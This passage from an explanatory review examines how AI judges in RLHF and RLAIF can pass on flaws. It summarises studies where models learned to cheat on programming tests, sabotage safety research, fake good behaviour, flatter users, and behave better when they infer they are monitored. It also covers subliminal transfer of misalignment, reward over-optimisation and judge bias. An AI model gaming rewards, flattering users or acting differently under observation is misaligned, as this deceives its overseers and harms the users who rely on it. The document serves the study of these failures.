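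If a judge can't spot security flaws and approves insecure code, developers could cause emergent misalignment by training the generator on examples much like those that Betley and colleagues wrote on purpose. MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic tested a related route in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025). They gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it with reinforcement learning on tasks where those tricks worked. The model learned to cheat and also became more likely to sabotage safety research and fake good behaviour. RLHF then restored good behaviour in ordinary conversation but not in tasks where the model acted on its own. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable prevented most of the wider misbehaviour, although it still cheated.

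Traits can pass between models through data that seems to contain no trace of them. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues prompted a model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They filtered the sequences and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on them. When asked for its favourite animal, the new model chose owls about 60% of the time, up from 12%. Misalignment also spread through numbers the same way.

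The effect generally required teacher and student to have the same base model, and a short calculation shows why. Suppose both start from the same parameters, and learning the trait has moved the teacher's parameters by a small amount $\Delta$. On any input, the teacher's output differs from the student's by about $J\Delta$, where the matrix $J$ describes how outputs respond to small changes in the parameters. If the student takes one small step to reduce the squared difference, it moves in the direction $J^\top J \Delta$. The overlap between this step and the teacher's change is

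$$\Delta \cdot J^\top J \Delta = \|J\Delta\|^2 \ge 0.$$

Imitating the teacher never moves the student away from the teacher's change and usually moves it closer, whatever the inputs are about. This is guaranteed only if the two models start from the same parameters.

The risk is therefore greatest when developers fine-tune a model on text from another version of itself, as they may when one generation of a model helps train the next. It should be smaller in weak-to-strong supervision, where the teacher is usually a different and smaller model. In RLAIF, the judge mostly chooses between replies. These choices carry much less information than whole texts, and these experiments didn't test them. Switching to a judge with a different base model should largely prevent subliminal learning, but not emergent misalignment, which depends on what the examples mean. Kim and colleagues' results suggest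 that many shared factual errors would also remain.

### Over-optimising the reward

Reinforcement learning rewards a generator for exploiting the judge's errors. The best-known measurements of this effect are in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), by Gao, Schulman and Hilton at OpenAI. They used a large reward model in place of human judgement so that they could calculate the "true" score of any reply. They trained smaller reward models on its labels, optimised generators against the smaller models and tracked the scores from both.

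The small model's score kept rising, while the true score rose and then fell. Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised generator and the original. When the researchers sampled $n$ replies and kept the one with the highest score, the true score closely followed

$$d(\alpha - \beta d),$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants that depend on the reward model. If $\alpha$ is 1 and $\beta$ is 0.25, the true score peaks at 1.0 when $d$ is 2, which corresponds to keeping the best of about 150 replies. At a $d$ of 3, or the best of about 22,000, it has dropped to 0.75. For reinforcement learning, the formula has $\log d$ in place of $d$ inside the brackets, so the shape is similar. Larger reward models and more training data delayed the decline but didn't prevent it.

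The KL penalty, which is meant to limit over-optimisation, didn't improve the true score that generators reached at a given distance from the starting point. It had much the same effect as stopping training early, although Gao and colleagues warn that this finding may depend on their settings. Their small reward models also came from the same family as the large one and were trained on its consistent labels. A reward model trained on inconsistent human judgements may well have worse errors.

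The problem persists when developers drop the separate reward model. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, observed a similar rise and fall with DPO. In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues combined several reward models by averaging their scores or taking the lowest. This helped, particularly when the models came from separate pretraining runs, but all the models still overrated some of the same features, and the generators learned to exploit them.

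Judges often overrate style. In *Style over Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) altered the replies of a model that had scored well with a GPT-4o mini judge. Changing an important fact in each reply lowered the model's score by 13%, while rewriting the replies in a sarcastic tone lowered it by 96%. A generator trained against this judge would gain much more from improving its style than its accuracy. Feuer and colleagues think this had already happened. The unaltered model had only 8 billion parameters but beat an early GPT-4 in 68% of comparisons, with long and blandly polite replies. These judges are now old, and the bias in current ones may be much larger or smaller.

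The clearest case in a deployed product is an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI released on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw three days later. The updated model flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI says it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable replies. It believes this and other changes weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. OpenAI released the update after good results in automated tests and trials with users, although some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off.

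This episode differs from the reading experiment by Wen, Zhong and colleagues, in which people couldn't tell in three minutes that a convincing answer was wrong. Flattery isn't hard to recognise, but the users who pressed the button were saying whether they liked a reply, and OpenAI trained the model as if they were saying whether the reply was good for them. Better judges wouldn't have helped much unless somebody had also asked them whether the reply was good for the user.

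### A comparison of whole pipelines

Most of these studies look at one stage of training. In *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment*, Osooli, Batool and colleagues (2026) compared four combinations of teacher and student training. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama teacher using either SFT or RLHF, had it label new pairs of replies, and trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama student on those labels using either SFT or RLAIF. Both datasets were about harmlessness.

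They looked for cases where the student was confidently wrong about which reply people preferred and the teacher was unsure. They call this "blind-spot deception", though they say it doesn't prove any intent to deceive. The confidence score compares the average log-probability per token that a model gives to the two replies, and runs from 0 to 1. A case counted if the student's score for the preferred reply was below 0.25 and the teacher's was between 0.25 and 0.75. The table gives these cases as a share of all the student's errors.

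| Teacher's training | Student's training | PKU-SafeRLHF data | HH-RLHF data |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | SFT | 0.2% | 2.3% |
| SFT | RLAIF | 1.9% | 16.2% |
| RLHF | SFT | 0.6% | 4.0% |
| RLHF | RLAIF | 45.7% | 7.3% |

With the same teacher and data, the student trained by RLAIF had a larger share of such errors in all four comparisons. One would expect this if reinforcement learning pushes a model to extremes where its teacher gives little guidance. But the effect's size varied widely, and the riskier way of training the teacher differed between datasets.

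Osooli and colleagues suggest using the variance of the student's confidence as an early warning of blind-spot errors. Across the eight results, its rank correlation with these errors was 0.93, or 0.89 without the most extreme result. Part of this correlation is almost guaranteed, because a student whose scores all stay close to 0.5 has a low variance and can't be confidently wrong. They didn't test whether reducing the variance would prevent any errors.

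A more basic problem with the study is that the students chose the wrong reply in 47–56% of the 5,000 test pairs, about as often as if they had guessed. Either they hadn't learned the preferences, or the confidence score doesn't capture what they had learned. In both cases, the figures are better evidence of when students are confident than of why they fail. The study also reports a standard deviation of 0.117 for the confidence scores of the student behind the 45.7% result, but its counts of that student's confident errors imply at least 0.147. The study is therefore weak evidence that RLAIF creates blind spots, although the design would be worth repeating with students that clearly beat chance.

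### If evaluation were easy

If developers had a judge that scored every output correctly with almost no effort, over-optimisation would mostly disappear, because the generator could raise its score only by doing better work. Wen, Zhong and colleagues saw something close to this when they rewarded answers that were actually correct. Supervisors would make fewer mistakes for students to copy, and it would matter less if a second judge shared the first one's blind spots, because there would be few of them. RLHF would also keep working as models became more capable than people. If people could evaluate outputs this easily themselves, they could catch an AI judge that was colluding with the generator. Of the six conditions under which Dung and Mai expect RLAIF to fail, easy evaluation would remove one by definition and greatly reduce the danger from two others, extreme capabilities and collusion.

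An accurate judge would only partly reduce emergent misalignment. It would not approve insecure code by accident, but somebody could still deliberately fine-tune the model on harmful examples. Subliminal learning would hardly change, because the number sequences had nothing wrong with them that a judge could find. The judge would have to predict what training on them would do, which is a different task from evaluating them.

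Dangerous generalisation would also remain a problem even if evaluation were easy. ICLR Blogposts' *Misalignment Patterns and RL Failure Modes in Frontier LLMs* describes a game-playing agent that is rewarded for reaching a coin, which is always at the right-hand end of the level in training. An agent that has learned to go right and an agent that has learned to find the coin both correctly get full marks, because both reach it. The first agent fails only when somebody moves the coin and it runs past. Developers can reduce this risk by training in more varied situations. Easy evaluation would help them see which agent had failed, but they would still have to think of testing with the coin in a different place.

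Deception is an even harder problem because the model may distinguish training from deployment. ICLR Blogposts also recounts experiments in which some models behaved better when they inferred that someone was monitoring them. Even a perfect judge of outputs would give such a model top scores throughout training, because all its outputs there would be good.
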